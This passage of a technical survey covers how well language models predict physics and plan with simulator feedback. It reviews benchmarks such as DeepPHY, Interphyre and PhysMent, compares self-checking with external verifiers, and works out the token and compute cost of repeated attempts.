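| PHYRE | Place one ball, ten attempts | 7.6% | 23.1% (o3) | not given |
| I-PHYRE | Remove blocks at the right times, ten attempts | 62.5% | 81.7% (o3) | not given |
| Pooltool | Billiards, up to 15 shots | 48.0% | 100% (GPT-4o-mini) | 100% |
| Angry Birds | Knock down structures with birds | 17.6% | 41.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 64.7% |
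| Cut the Rope | Cut ropes so that a sweet reaches its target | 11.4% | 26.1% (Claude Opus 4) | 41.4% |

A model's first attempt at a PHYRE puzzle tests prediction most directly, because the model has seen only the starting scene. Every model solved fewer than 4% of the puzzles this way. OpenAI's o3 solved 2.9%, compared with 1.1% for random choice.

The answer format explains some of the failures, since many puzzles probably have no solution among the 125 permitted choices. The random program's results give a rough upper limit on how many are solvable. Over five runs of ten attempts each, the share of puzzles it had solved at least once rose to 7.8%, 13.6%, 17.7%, 20.0% and finally 22.7%, so the fifth run added 2.7%. Ten random picks from 125 have about an 8% chance of hitting a solution even when there is only one, so at most about 34% of the puzzles (2.7% divided by 8%) can have been solvable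 but still unsolved before that run. Adding the 20% already solved puts the limit at little more than half of the puzzles. o3's 23.1% after ten attempts looks considerably better as a share of the solvable puzzles, although its first attempts remain poor.

I-PHYRE has the opposite problem, since its puzzles are easy to solve by luck. Red balls must fall into an abyss, and the solver chooses which grey blocks to remove and when. Random choices solved 20.5% of the 40 puzzles at the first attempt and 62.5% within ten. o3 reached 81.7%, which is a real improvement, but 11 of the 16 models did worse than random. Some seem to have stopped trying anything new. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, solved 38.3% of the puzzles in two attempts and no more in the next eight.

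The perfect score at billiards is also misleading. Xu and colleagues found that models generally hit the ball at full power along the most direct line to a pocket and rarely used spin. GPT-4o-mini kept repeating one such shot. The simulated table responded the same way every time, so a shot that had worked by chance kept working.

Xu and colleagues tested every model with a second prompt that asked it to first predict what its action would do, and this often lowered the score. On I-PHYRE, the prediction prompt lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score after ten attempts from 67.5% to 55.0%. On PHYRE, o3's score fell from 23.1% to 21.4%. In Kinetix, asking for predictions often hurt performance, especially on the harder tasks.

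There were exceptions on PHYRE, where making a prediction raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 2.5% to 12.9% and Claude Opus 4's from 7.2% to 13.3%. Both had scored worse than random choice without the prediction, so the longer prompt may have fixed some other problem, such as choosing spots where the ball didn't fit.

An example from Kinetix suggests why a prediction may not help. Claude Sonnet 4 had to move a robot arm towards a green object. It sensibly described how the arm would swing to the right, unfold and come closer, but its first and fifth motor commands were identical, and its twelfth differed from them in only one value. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' understanding of physics lets them describe motion but not control it. A description such as "the arm moves closer" fits many different commands, so the model can't use it to choose the right one. A numerical prediction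 might have helped it choose, but the prompt never asked for one.

### Interphyre in 2026

The models tested in DeepPHY are now old, and they received each scene only as pictures. Interphyre removes some of the doubts about what such scores mean. It has 25 levels with 10,000 variations each, and a search program has confirmed that every variation can be solved. It describes each scene in text, with the exact position and size of every object, so misreading an image can't explain a failure. The solver can also place the red ball without being restricted to a grid.

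Chandra and colleagues tested several models on eight levels without letting them experiment or learn from earlier puzzles. The table shows the share of variations solved by random valid placements, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Level | What the red ball must bring about | Random | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down to Earth | A ball rolls off a platform and drops to the floor | 8% | 35% | 68% |
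| Falling in Place | A ball leaves a platform in time to meet a falling jar | 1% | 29% | 33% |
| Basket Case | A ball reaches the ground without landing in a basket | 4% | 13% | 19% |
| Two Body | One ball runs into another | 4% | 6% | 14% |
| Tipping Point | An upright bar tips towards a wall | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Cliffhanger | An upright bar topples off a platform | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pass the Parcel | A chain of events runs through a ramp and two baskets | 0% | 0% | 0% |
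| Catapult | A lever flings a ball into a basket | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger OpenAI model, attempted the last two levels in the table. It solved 6% of the variations on one and none on the other.

The best scores are on a level that needs only a push and a drop, while almost no model solves the catapult or ramp levels. This fits the idea that errors build up along a chain of contacts. Cliffhanger fits less well, since toppling a bar sounds simple. It may be hard because it requires precision, as the bar has to fall past the edge of the platform and random placements never achieved this either.

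Access to the simulator helped, but less than one might expect. With up to 25 turns to run experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11% of the catapult puzzles and 20% of the Pass the Parcel puzzles. Letting the agent keep notes from earlier puzzles raised these scores much further.

### Does "cannot" hold?

People often sum up such results by saying that language models cannot predict physics. The evidence for this claim depends on whether it means that present models usually fail, that training doesn't fix the problem, or that no language model could ever succeed.

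Present models fail at many tasks that look simple. GPT-6 Astra's results on Interphyre show that a frontier model still failed at such tasks in 2026, at least when it had to predict chains of contacts without running a simulation.

The best evidence that training doesn't fix the problem comes from *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model learns physics better by acting, as children seem to. The main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, is small and open, and it was shown pictures of towers of two to four blocks. In one version of the task, the top block was off-centre and the model had to say how far to move it sideways. In another, the loose block lay on the floor beside the tower. In a third, the model only had to say whether the tower was stable.

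Some copies of the model learned by trial and error, with a reward that depended on the resulting tower, and others learned from examples of correct answers. Both methods worked almost perfectly on the task they had practised. For instance, a model trained to centre the top block scored 20 out of 20 on new towers. The same model scored slightly below zero when it had to move the block on the floor, although the only real difference was that the block had further to go. Trial and error had no clear advantage over learning from examples.

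Schulze Buschoff and colleagues infer that the models learned task-specific shortcuts rather than physical rules. Their further tests were more encouraging. They could decode whether a tower was stable from the model's internal activity, even before any training, though a few pixels in the image might be enough to reveal this. An older model that had been trained to move the top block later learned to judge stability faster than an untrained copy, so some of its earlier learning had carried over.

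Chandra and colleagues found a similar hint in Interphyre. On three levels, the internal activity of the small model Qwen3-8B predicted better than chance what would happen if a scene were altered, but only when the researchers accounted for how each puzzle was to be solved. Both findings suggest that models contain physical information that they don't use.

The tower study doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a frontier model on thousands of different physical tasks. Its largest model had 32 billion parameters, the training adjusted only small add-on parts of each network, and most tasks took a single move.

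Training on more video may not be enough to teach a model intuitive physics. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether video models, which have no language, could tell possible events from impossible ones. Guessing gives a score of 50%, and people score 96%. A model trained on more than a million hours of video scored 52%, and one trained on 472 hours from cameras worn by three young children scored 50%.

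Other training has produced gains. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with only 1.5 billion parameters on the text games that GPT-4 had struggled with, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for predicting the next state correctly. The reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 32.9% to 63.2%, close to GPT-4's 64.8%.

Most of that gain came from steps in which nothing changed, where accuracy rose from 38.9% to 83.7%. When something did change, accuracy rose only from 24.2% to 33.8%, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4. By the aⁿ formula, the chance of correctly predicting three changes in a row rose from 1.4% to 3.9%, which is still too low for the model to be a usable simulator.

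Li and colleagues had more success with transfer. They trained models on data from a physics simulator, which improved results on liquids by up to 20.7% and also helped with kinds of physics the training hadn't covered. This is evidence that physical training can carry over. It doesn't contradict the tower study, because Li and colleagues tested whether models could recognise plausible motion, while the tower study required a model to give a number.

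Longer reasoning can also replace some simulator runs. On Interphyre's catapult and ramp levels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19% of the puzzles with notes from earlier puzzles but no simulator. When Chandra and colleagues let it reason for longer, it solved 45%. The notes came from earlier simulator runs, so the model had more than general knowledge to draw on, but it still had to apply the notes to new scenes without simulating them.

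These limits don't make it impossible for a model to simulate physics. If it writes out its working, it can in principle calculate one time step after another until it reaches its output limit. It can check each step to raise the per-step accuracy a, and keep more digits so that its predictions for chaotic systems stay accurate a little longer. All of this takes tokens, and a physics engine does the same work with far less computation. A model can also write a program to do the arithmetic, as Claude Opus 5 did for its robot arm, but then it is using a simulator it built itself.

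Better training may reduce the model's errors and shorten its step-by-step reasoning, but it can't remove the limit that chaos places on prediction. When the prediction is about a real machine, that limit applies to the simulator too, because nobody can measure the machine's starting state with unlimited precision.

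## How simulator feedback shapes the next attempt

When a candidate fails, the verifier loop can give the model anything from "failed" to a complete record of the run. Suppose a catapult should throw a ball to position 3.50 but throws it to 4.78, as in the Interphyre puzzle. The table shows what five kinds of feedback might contain.

| Feedback | Example | What the model can do with it | Where it breaks |
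|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "Failed" | Avoid repeating the same candidate | It gives no direction for a change |
| Score | "Missed by 1.28" | See whether a change helped | It doesn't show which part to change |
| Diagnosis | "The ball left the arm too late" | Change the part at fault | The model may not know how to fix the fault |
| Full state | Position and speed of every object at every step | Look for the cause itself | The record can be very long, and it may not show progress |
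| Answers to questions | "At 0.4 seconds, the ball was at height 2.1" | Collect only the facts it needs | The model may ask the wrong questions or stop too soon |

In tests, more detail has not always led to better candidates.

### Self-checking and external checking in 2024

After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, many researchers hoped that a language model could provide its own feedback. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model that fails at first might still spot and correct its mistake. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this idea with GPT-4 on four types of task, using 100 tasks of each type.

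In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The other two problem types were plain Blocksworld and Blocksworld with disguised names. A simple program can check any answer exactly, and for Blocksworld the program was VAL.

GPT-4 first attempted each task once. In a second test, it criticised and revised its own answers for up to 15 rounds. Next, the exact checker provided the feedback instead, reporting only that the answer was wrong, what the first error was, or what all the errors were. Finally, the researchers removed the feedback and sent GPT-4 the same prompt repeatedly until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

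| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-checking | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Checker, pass or fail | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker, all errors | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| 15 independent attempts, with checker | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 independent attempts, with checker | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

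Self-checking lowered accuracy on three of the four problem types, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans in disguised Blocksworld. A loop that relies on such a checker discards good answers and goes on to produce worse ones. GPT-4's criticism was also unreliable and often mentioned links that were not in the network.

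Plain Blocksworld was the exception, where GPT-4 rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans and self-checking raised its accuracy from 40% to 55%. But it accepted 64 of 345 faulty plans, so even in its best case it was not a sound verifier.

The exact checker raised accuracy on every type of task, and on most of them independent attempts did about as well as attempts made with feedback. Stechly and colleagues concluded that much of the benefit came from making enough guesses and having a sound verifier pick out a correct one. Independent attempts also use fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

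Their own results for plain Blocksworld don't fit this conclusion well. With reports on the first error, GPT-4 solved 87% of the tasks within 15 rounds, compared with 72% for 25 independent attempts. The reports must have led it to plans that it rarely proposed without them. In the disguised version, GPT-4 solved only 8% of the tasks with such reports. A typical one said that the action "succumb" was invalid because "pain object" was not true, which is useful only if the model can turn that diagnosis into a correct change.

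### Later evidence

External checking also worked better than self-criticism in later tests. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models designed machines in BesiegeField, a test environment built on the video game Besiege. Each design is a short program that lists the parts, what each part attaches to and which way it faces. One task is to throw a boulder as far as possible.

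Each model criticised and edited its designs without running them, then edited them again with feedback from the simulator. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, editing without the simulator barely changed the average throwing score, from 8.5 to 8.2, and editing with simulator feedback raised it to 15.7. On a track-driving task, Gemini's average fell from 27.9 to 17.8 without the simulator, then rose to 30.0 with it. Some of the improvement came from extra attempts, because the second stage tried several edits in each round and kept the best.

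The evidence on whether feedback beats independent attempts is mixed. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a model writes a list of rules that should work across many versions of a task. On randomly generated grids, feedback from a verifier beat independent restarts by about 14 percentage points when both had the same limit on rounds. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) describes a weaker effect on planning tasks checked with VAL, where reports on specific faults only occasionally fixed a nearly correct plan.

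Models can also fail to use good advice. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compared three kinds of feedback: a statement that the answer was wrong, criticism from the model itself, and criticism from a stronger model that had the correct answer. It concluded that language models struggle to use external feedback fully.

Together, these studies weaken the claim that feedback improves little on repeated guessing. They support the narrower claim that a planning loop needs a reliable external check before anything else.

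### Pass or fail, and scores

If the simulator reports only that a plan failed, the model can rule out only that plan. This helps when there are few candidates, such as the 125 permitted answers in DeepPHY's version of PHYRE. It helps much less when the model can place a ball anywhere, because almost every option remains.

A score also shows which of two failures came closer. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, measured how much this helps on 100 billiards layouts with ten goals. A language model turned each goal, such as potting a ball after two cushion bounces, into a program that gives partial credit for meeting some of the conditions or coming close. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, then looked for a good shot.

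The search succeeded more often when feedback gave partial credit than when it was only pass or fail, at every budget from 50 to 1,000 samples. With pass or fail, all failed attempts get the same score, so the search has no guidance until it finds a success by luck.

Simulator scores don't make up for bad proposals. Zhang and colleagues tested a program that built random machines, changed them at random and kept those that scored best. With about as many simulator runs as Gemini, the program averaged 0.9 at throwing, compared with Gemini's 15.7.

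A score gives the planner little information about what to change. If a revised catapult throws less far in the simulator than the old one, the edit was probably a mistake, but the score doesn't identify the cause, which could be a short arm, a broken support or a late release.

### Reports on what went wrong

Zhang and colleagues compared three levels of detail on the throwing task. With the least detail, the model received only a score. Basic feedback added the boulder's greatest distance and height, and its position every 0.2 seconds. Targeted feedback added requested measurements of one part over a chosen period, such as the length of a spring or the direction a block faced. The table shows each model's average score.

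| Model | Score only | Basic feedback | Basic and targeted feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.68 | 14.89 | 15.73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5.75 | 8.50 | 9.10 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.81 | 4.05 | 5.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.76 | 4.37 | 4.82 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 4.79 | 4.89 | 4.62 |
| o3 | 7.05 | 4.06 | 5.34 |

Four of the six models improved with each addition to the feedback, and most of their improvement usually came from the basic feedback. The boulder's path is enough to show whether the machine released it too early, too late or not at all. Doubao's scores hardly changed, and o3 did best when it was given only the score. The averages with full feedback cover only two to six working machines per model, so chance could explain o3's result and some of the smaller gains.

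Knowing the fault doesn't always lead to a correct repair. One of Gemini's catapults had a sound general design but failed to throw because the container for the boulder was in the wrong place. The researchers made it work by moving a few parts by hand. To make the same change, a language model has to choose the right attachment point and direction, and a small mistake in either can stop the whole machine from working.

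Models also tended to keep repairing a design when they should have replaced it. Zhang and colleagues gave the same parts and similar feedback to people with little experience of the game. These players switched between planning, quick trials and complete redesigns, while the models mostly made small edits to their first idea. A report that a support broke doesn't show whether a stronger support would be enough or the whole mechanism is unsuitable.

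A record of earlier edits can stop a model from repeating mistakes, though the benefit varies by model. Without this record, the share of edits that produced a valid machine fell from 94% to 54% for Claude Opus 4 but rose from 83% to 92% for Qwen3-Coder.

### The full state after each step

In a PDDL task, the full state is often short enough to show the model after every action. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps by giving Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 102 Blocksworld tasks with a limit of 180 seconds each.

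In the direct method, the model wrote a complete plan and a program checked it. If the plan failed, the model started over with no information about the failure. It typically needed two attempts on the tasks it solved and made about 15 on those it didn't.

In the step-by-step method, the model chose one action at a time in a simulator called PyPDDLEngine. After each action, it saw which facts were now true, and it could ask for a list of permitted actions or return to the start. The table compares both methods with the classical planner Fast Downward.

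| Method | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 | none |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 | 44,705 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 | 254,796 |

The model solved three more tasks when it was given every state, but it used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Each method was run only once per task, so the difference could be due to chance. In six tasks, the step-by-step model wrongly or prematurely concluded that no solution existed and stopped. The direct method solved four of those six.

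Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to missing information in the feedback. After each action, the feedback shows that the action was allowed and how the blocks are now arranged, but the model has to infer whether it is any closer to the goal. This can be hard in Blocksworld because a good plan may first take apart stacks that look nearly finished. The researchers suggest adding an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, but they have not yet tested this.

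The time limit may also have held back the step-by-step method. It needs hundreds of simulator calls to produce a plan with hundreds of actions, while the direct method can write the whole plan at once. In one group of ten hard tasks, the step-by-step method solved two and the direct method solved five.

The result may not carry over to physical tasks. The next state is much harder to predict there than in Blocksworld, so seeing it should help the planner more.

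### Turning a recording into a list of events

A full recording of a physical scene is often too long to give to a model, since a few seconds of movement can take up tens of thousands of tokens. BesiegeField can record the position, direction, speed and condition of every part of a machine. Zhang and colleagues found it impractical to give models all of this data, so their basic feedback gives the boulder's position only five times per second. This feedback can miss a brief event, such as one part knocking against another.

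Memery and Subr shortened recordings by turning them into lists of events. Their system starts with 12 labels for a given simulated world, such as "bounce" or "ball pocketed". For each label, a language model writes many small programs that try to detect the event in the simulator's data, and an evolutionary search keeps and varies the best ones. Each program receives the score

ν = ρ + η − λ − ψ.

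Here ρ measures whether runs in which the objects move similarly also produce similar patterns of events, and η measures how much the program differs from the detectors already chosen. The last two terms penalize long programs (λ) and slow ones (ψ). This scoring needs no hand-labelled recordings.

The researchers tested the lists on three DeepPHY worlds, with up to ten attempts per task. The models received either images of each failed run or the starting image and a list of events. The table shows the success rates of a small and a larger open model from Alibaba, with labels chosen by people.

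| World | Qwen3.5-2B, images | Qwen3.5-2B, events | Qwen3.6-27B, images | Qwen3.6-27B, events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | 8.1% | 9.3% | 13.2% | 22.2% |
| I-PHYRE | 21.1% | 36.1% | 45.4% | 55.5% |
| Pooltool (billiards) | 33.3% | 70.0% | 49.4% | 86.5% |

Event lists helped most at billiards, where the order of collisions largely explains why a shot failed. They helped the small model very little on PHYRE, possibly because the model still had to choose a better position after learning what happened. Labels suggested by a language model worked about as well as those chosen by people, except on I-PHYRE, where they tended to do worse. Event lists also reduced the tokens needed to summarize a billiards run, from about 5,500 with images to about 960.

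The study compared event lists only with images, so it doesn't show that the lists are better than a table of positions. Some of the improvement may have come simply from replacing images with text.

Some detectors reported events at the wrong time or place, and some rejected versions used a fixed speed threshold that gave nearly the same output for every run. Each set of detectors works in only one simulated world. An event without a label doesn't appear in the list, even if it caused the failure.

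The evolutionary search may not be essential. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the detectors directly, another Qwen model succeeded in 73% of the billiards tasks. The same Qwen model had succeeded in 81% with the evolved detectors and 46% with images.

### Answers to the model's own questions

A model that can query the simulator doesn't need a complete recording, but it has to choose useful queries. The agent in the catapult puzzle did this well, using each landing point to choose its next test.

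In *PhysMent*, Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested this skill separately from planning. They put models in 105 scenes simulated by MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics, and asked questions that the starting information doesn't answer. For example, one task is to find out which of several spheres is hollow by watching them roll, and another is to measure how slippery a surface is.

The models had 26 tools, including commands to apply a force, advance time, read a speed or add an object. Each model was told how many rounds it had and could use several tools per round. Running out of rounds before answering counted as a wrong answer.

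| Model | Correct with 5 rounds | Correct with 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| GLM-5 | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.7% | 27.6% |

Extra rounds more than doubled the scores of Gemini and Kimi but made no real difference to GPT-5.5 or Claude. Some models stopped experimenting too early. In one scene, the model should have tilted a slope until an object began to slide. Instead, it gave the slope's current angle as its answer after using only two of its five rounds. Models also failed because they let too little simulated time pass, confused two objects or put the wrong measurement into a formula.

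Relying on measurements didn't guarantee a correct answer either. Chan and colleagues calculated what share of the numbers in each model's reasoning came from the simulator. GLM-5 had the highest share, at 74%, and DeepSeek R1 the lowest, at 51%. Yet DeepSeek R1 answered slightly more questions correctly on average, probably because its physics knowledge was often sufficient with fewer measurements.

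The lowest scores were on scenes that involve one physical concept but need a long series of experiments, each depending on the last. GPT-5.5 did best with 36.7%, and four of the seven models scored below 7%. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of planning the experiments. That can't be the whole explanation, because every model did better on scenes that combine several concepts and need a similarly long series of experiments. The topics, which included ladders and turning forces, may also have been harder.

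In nearly 3,000 runs, the automatic marker rejected 150 physically correct answers that differed from the expected answer in rounding or wording.

### Using errors to correct the simulator

In the examples so far, the simulator's settings were correct and the model only had to improve its answer. To simulate a real scene, somebody first has to find the friction, mass and other physical properties. *LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar feedback loop to estimate them.

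Their main test has bottles, wine glasses and martini glasses on a tray. A video shows a pusher hitting the tray. The system must then predict which objects will stay upright in a different arrangement, after a push at a different speed. It has to estimate four properties for each type of object (sliding friction, stiffness, damping and inertia), so there are up to 12 unknown numbers. The method works as follows:

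1. The language model receives the objects' paths from the video and writes a program that contains a guess for each property, such as `sliding_friction = 0.4`.
2. MuJoCo runs the program and produces simulated paths.
3. Another program compares these with the observed paths and calculates a single error, E(Φ) = ‖τ_sim(Φ) − τ_obs‖, where Φ is the set of guesses and τ stands for the paths.
4. The model receives its earlier programs with their errors and makes new guesses. This continues for up to 30 rounds, or until the error is below 0.1.
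5. A vision-language model reconstructs the new arrangement from images in a similar loop of up to five rounds.
6. The simulator runs the new scene with the best estimates and shows which objects remain standing.

The feedback in step 4 is only a score, but the model also receives the names of the quantities it is adjusting, so it can use general knowledge about them. For example, if an object slid in the video but fell over in the simulation, the model may try lower friction.

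The researchers compared the method with two standard ways of searching for good numbers: CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the error to choose each new guess. When every method received the correct arrangement of objects, 50.8% of predictions were correct with random properties, 75.8% with CMA-ES, and between 77.3% and 79.8% with the language models. The margins of error for CMA-ES and the language models were three to five percentage points, so the language models' lead over CMA-ES is uncertain.

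The full system scored 66.3%, compared with 59.7% when CMA-ES estimated the properties instead of the language model. But the full system used GPT-4.1 to reconstruct the arrangement, while the CMA-ES version used the weaker GPT-4o. When both used GPT-4o, the scores were 62.0% and 59.7%. The property estimates were also close, with an average friction error of 0.30 for the language model and 0.35 for CMA-ES, while CMA-ES was slightly better on damping.

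The language model had a clearer lead in a second test, where the task was to identify which objects would collide. Its answers overlapped with the correct ones by 97.2%, compared with 91.7% for Bayesian optimisation and 85.2% for CMA-ES, though the test had only 35 problems. The language model also needed far more computation than either of the other methods.

Cherian and colleagues then filmed a robot hand pushing a tray of boxes. The language-model method, CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation reproduced the original video about equally well, but the language model's estimates gave better predictions for pushes at other speeds. The true mass of a box was about 18 grams. The language-model method estimated 12.0 grams with OpenAI's o1 and 8.7 with GPT-4o, while CMA-ES estimated 0.76 and Bayesian optimisation 49.1.

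Such different masses can fit the same video because some motions reveal very little about mass. A box that slides freely across a level surface at speed v stops after a distance of

d = v² / (2μg),

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.4 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the box slides about 2 centimetres, whether it weighs 1 gram or 50. More rounds of feedback from this motion would improve the estimate of friction but not of mass. The resulting simulator could match the video perfectly and still give the wrong answer when the robot has to lift the box.

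## What repeated simulator calls cost

Every attempt in a verifier loop requires computation both for the model to write a candidate and for the simulator to run it. The total computation for a task depends mainly on the number of attempts.

### How many attempts to expect

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and that the verifier always recognises a success. Let A be the average number of attempts. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the loop where it started. So A = 1 + (1 − p)A, which gives

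A = 1/p.

The average isn't a safe budget, because an unlucky run can take much longer. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this chance down to δ, the budget must be at least

N = ln δ / ln(1 − p).

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Average attempts | Budget for a 95% chance | Budget for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 4% | 25 | 74 | 113 |
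| 1% | 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At p = 4%, half of all runs finish within 17 attempts, but about one in 20 needs more than 73.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to verifiers that make mistakes. If the verifier wrongly rejects one in five good candidates, the average number of attempts at p = 4% rises from 25 to about 31. False approvals lower the average, but only because the loop stops with a bad plan.

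### Why real tasks take longer

The formulas assume that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that p is 7.9% for half the tasks and 0.1% for the other half. The average p is still 4%, but 74 attempts per task now solve only about 53% of the tasks, not 95%, because nearly all of the harder tasks fail. Reaching 95% takes about 2,300 attempts per task.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in repeated attempts by Pythia, a family of small open models, at 128 competition maths problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, N, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate across all the problems fell much more slowly, roughly as N⁻ᵇ for some constant b.

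They also proved that the average follows such a power law if the density of very hard tasks, those with p close to zero, is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. In the simplest case, b = 1 and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of tasks still unsolved after N attempts is then 1/(N + 1), so nine attempts leave 10% unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. If every task had p = 50%, nine attempts would leave only 0.2% unsolved.

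Physics puzzles show the same pattern on a small scale. In DeepPHY's version of PHYRE, random placements solved 1.1% of puzzles on the first attempt. If every puzzle had been equally difficult, ten random attempts at each would have solved 10.5% of them, but the actual figure was 7.6%.

An engineer who measures an average p on a few trial tasks will therefore tend to set too small a budget. Repeated failures are also evidence that a task is hard. In the two-group example, a task that has failed 50 times has about a 98% chance of being in the harder group, and the next attempt has only about a 0.2% chance of success. It then makes more sense to change the method than to keep trying.

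### The growing prompt

The total cost of N attempts is

N × (model cost + simulator cost),

if each attempt costs the same. In a loop with feedback, the model's share grows, because each new prompt usually repeats all the earlier candidates and reports. If the task description takes n tokens and each failed attempt adds m more, the model reads

Nn + mN(N − 1)/2

tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of N. The table uses a task description of 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 tokens per failure.

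| Attempts | Tokens read without history | Tokens read with full history |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 65,000 |
| 25 | 50,000 | 350,000 |
| 74 | 148,000 | 2,849,000 |

The step-by-step planner in PyPDDLEngine used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task as the planner that wrote whole plans, probably in part because its prompts kept growing.

Model providers reduce this cost with caching. They store their processing of the start of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt starts with the same text, roughly a tenth of the normal input price according to *The Harness Effect* (2026). Only the newest report is then charged at the full price, as *TurnCost* (2026) explains. In the example with 25 attempts, 26,000 tokens are charged at the full price and 324,000 at the reduced one, which together cost as much as 58,400 full-price tokens. The cost still grows with the square of N, but it is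 much lower.

A slow simulator can cancel the discount on stored text. Providers charge for storage by how long it lasts, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) used the rate for five-minute storage in its analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a simulation runs for an hour, the stored text may expire before the result comes back.

Sending less history also reduces token use. Zhao's team gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 maths problems in which each answer fed into the next problem. When they repeated the full history, the model used 35,124 input tokens per chain and got the right final answer in 67 of 70 chains. When they passed on only the results that the next problem needed and had the model check each step, it used 3,217 tokens and got all 70 right.

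It is harder to tell which parts of a failed plan the next attempt will need. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the record of earlier attempts with a summary. The success rate hardly changed on programming tasks but fell by 14.4 percentage points on a set of medical questions.

### One after another or all at once

Independent attempts can run in parallel, which saves time but wastes money on unneeded candidates. The table shows this trade-off at p = 4% when batches continue until one contains a success.

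| Attempts per batch | Average attempts paid for | Average batches to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 74 | 78 | 1.05 |

Batches of ten look like a good compromise here. They use about a fifth more attempts than running one at a time, but cut the waiting time by almost nine-tenths if ten copies of the simulator can run at once.

Revision with feedback has to run in sequence because each attempt depends on the feedback from the last one. It is worth the wait only if the feedback raises the success rate, and studies outside physics suggest that this depends on what the feedback contains. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models repeatedly on questions from AIME, an American maths contest, without giving them outside information. Independent attempts did better than revisions. In *ReAPO*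 (2026), a small model was told when its answer to a question from the same contest was wrong. Independent attempts did slightly better when the model was allowed very few answers, but when it was allowed many, they needed about 1.7 times as many answers as revision to reach the same success rate.

Yen and colleagues found a much larger gain from detailed feedback. On 28 tasks that needed specialist knowledge, none of six models solved more than about 14% in up to five independent attempts. With criticism after each failure, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% within five attempts. The critic could see the marking criteria, though, which made its advice unusually good. On a set of 30 such tasks, when the critic knew the criteria, later attempts met 73.8% of the requirements that the first attempt had failed. With only a pass-or-fail verdict, they met 34.4%, slightly less than the 36.5% for independent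 attempts.

Some revisions wasted a call. On programming tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted the same code in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. If the simulator is deterministic, the loop can avoid these repeat calls by comparing each candidate with earlier ones before running it.

### A cheap simulator and an expensive one

Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and each answer, including the reasoning, takes 2,000 tokens and 20 seconds. With a 2,000-token task description, an independent attempt costs 2.4 cents before the simulator runs. The cheap simulator is a puzzle engine that takes a tenth of a second and costs almost nothing. The expensive one computes the airflow around a part, which takes two hours and $5 of computer time.

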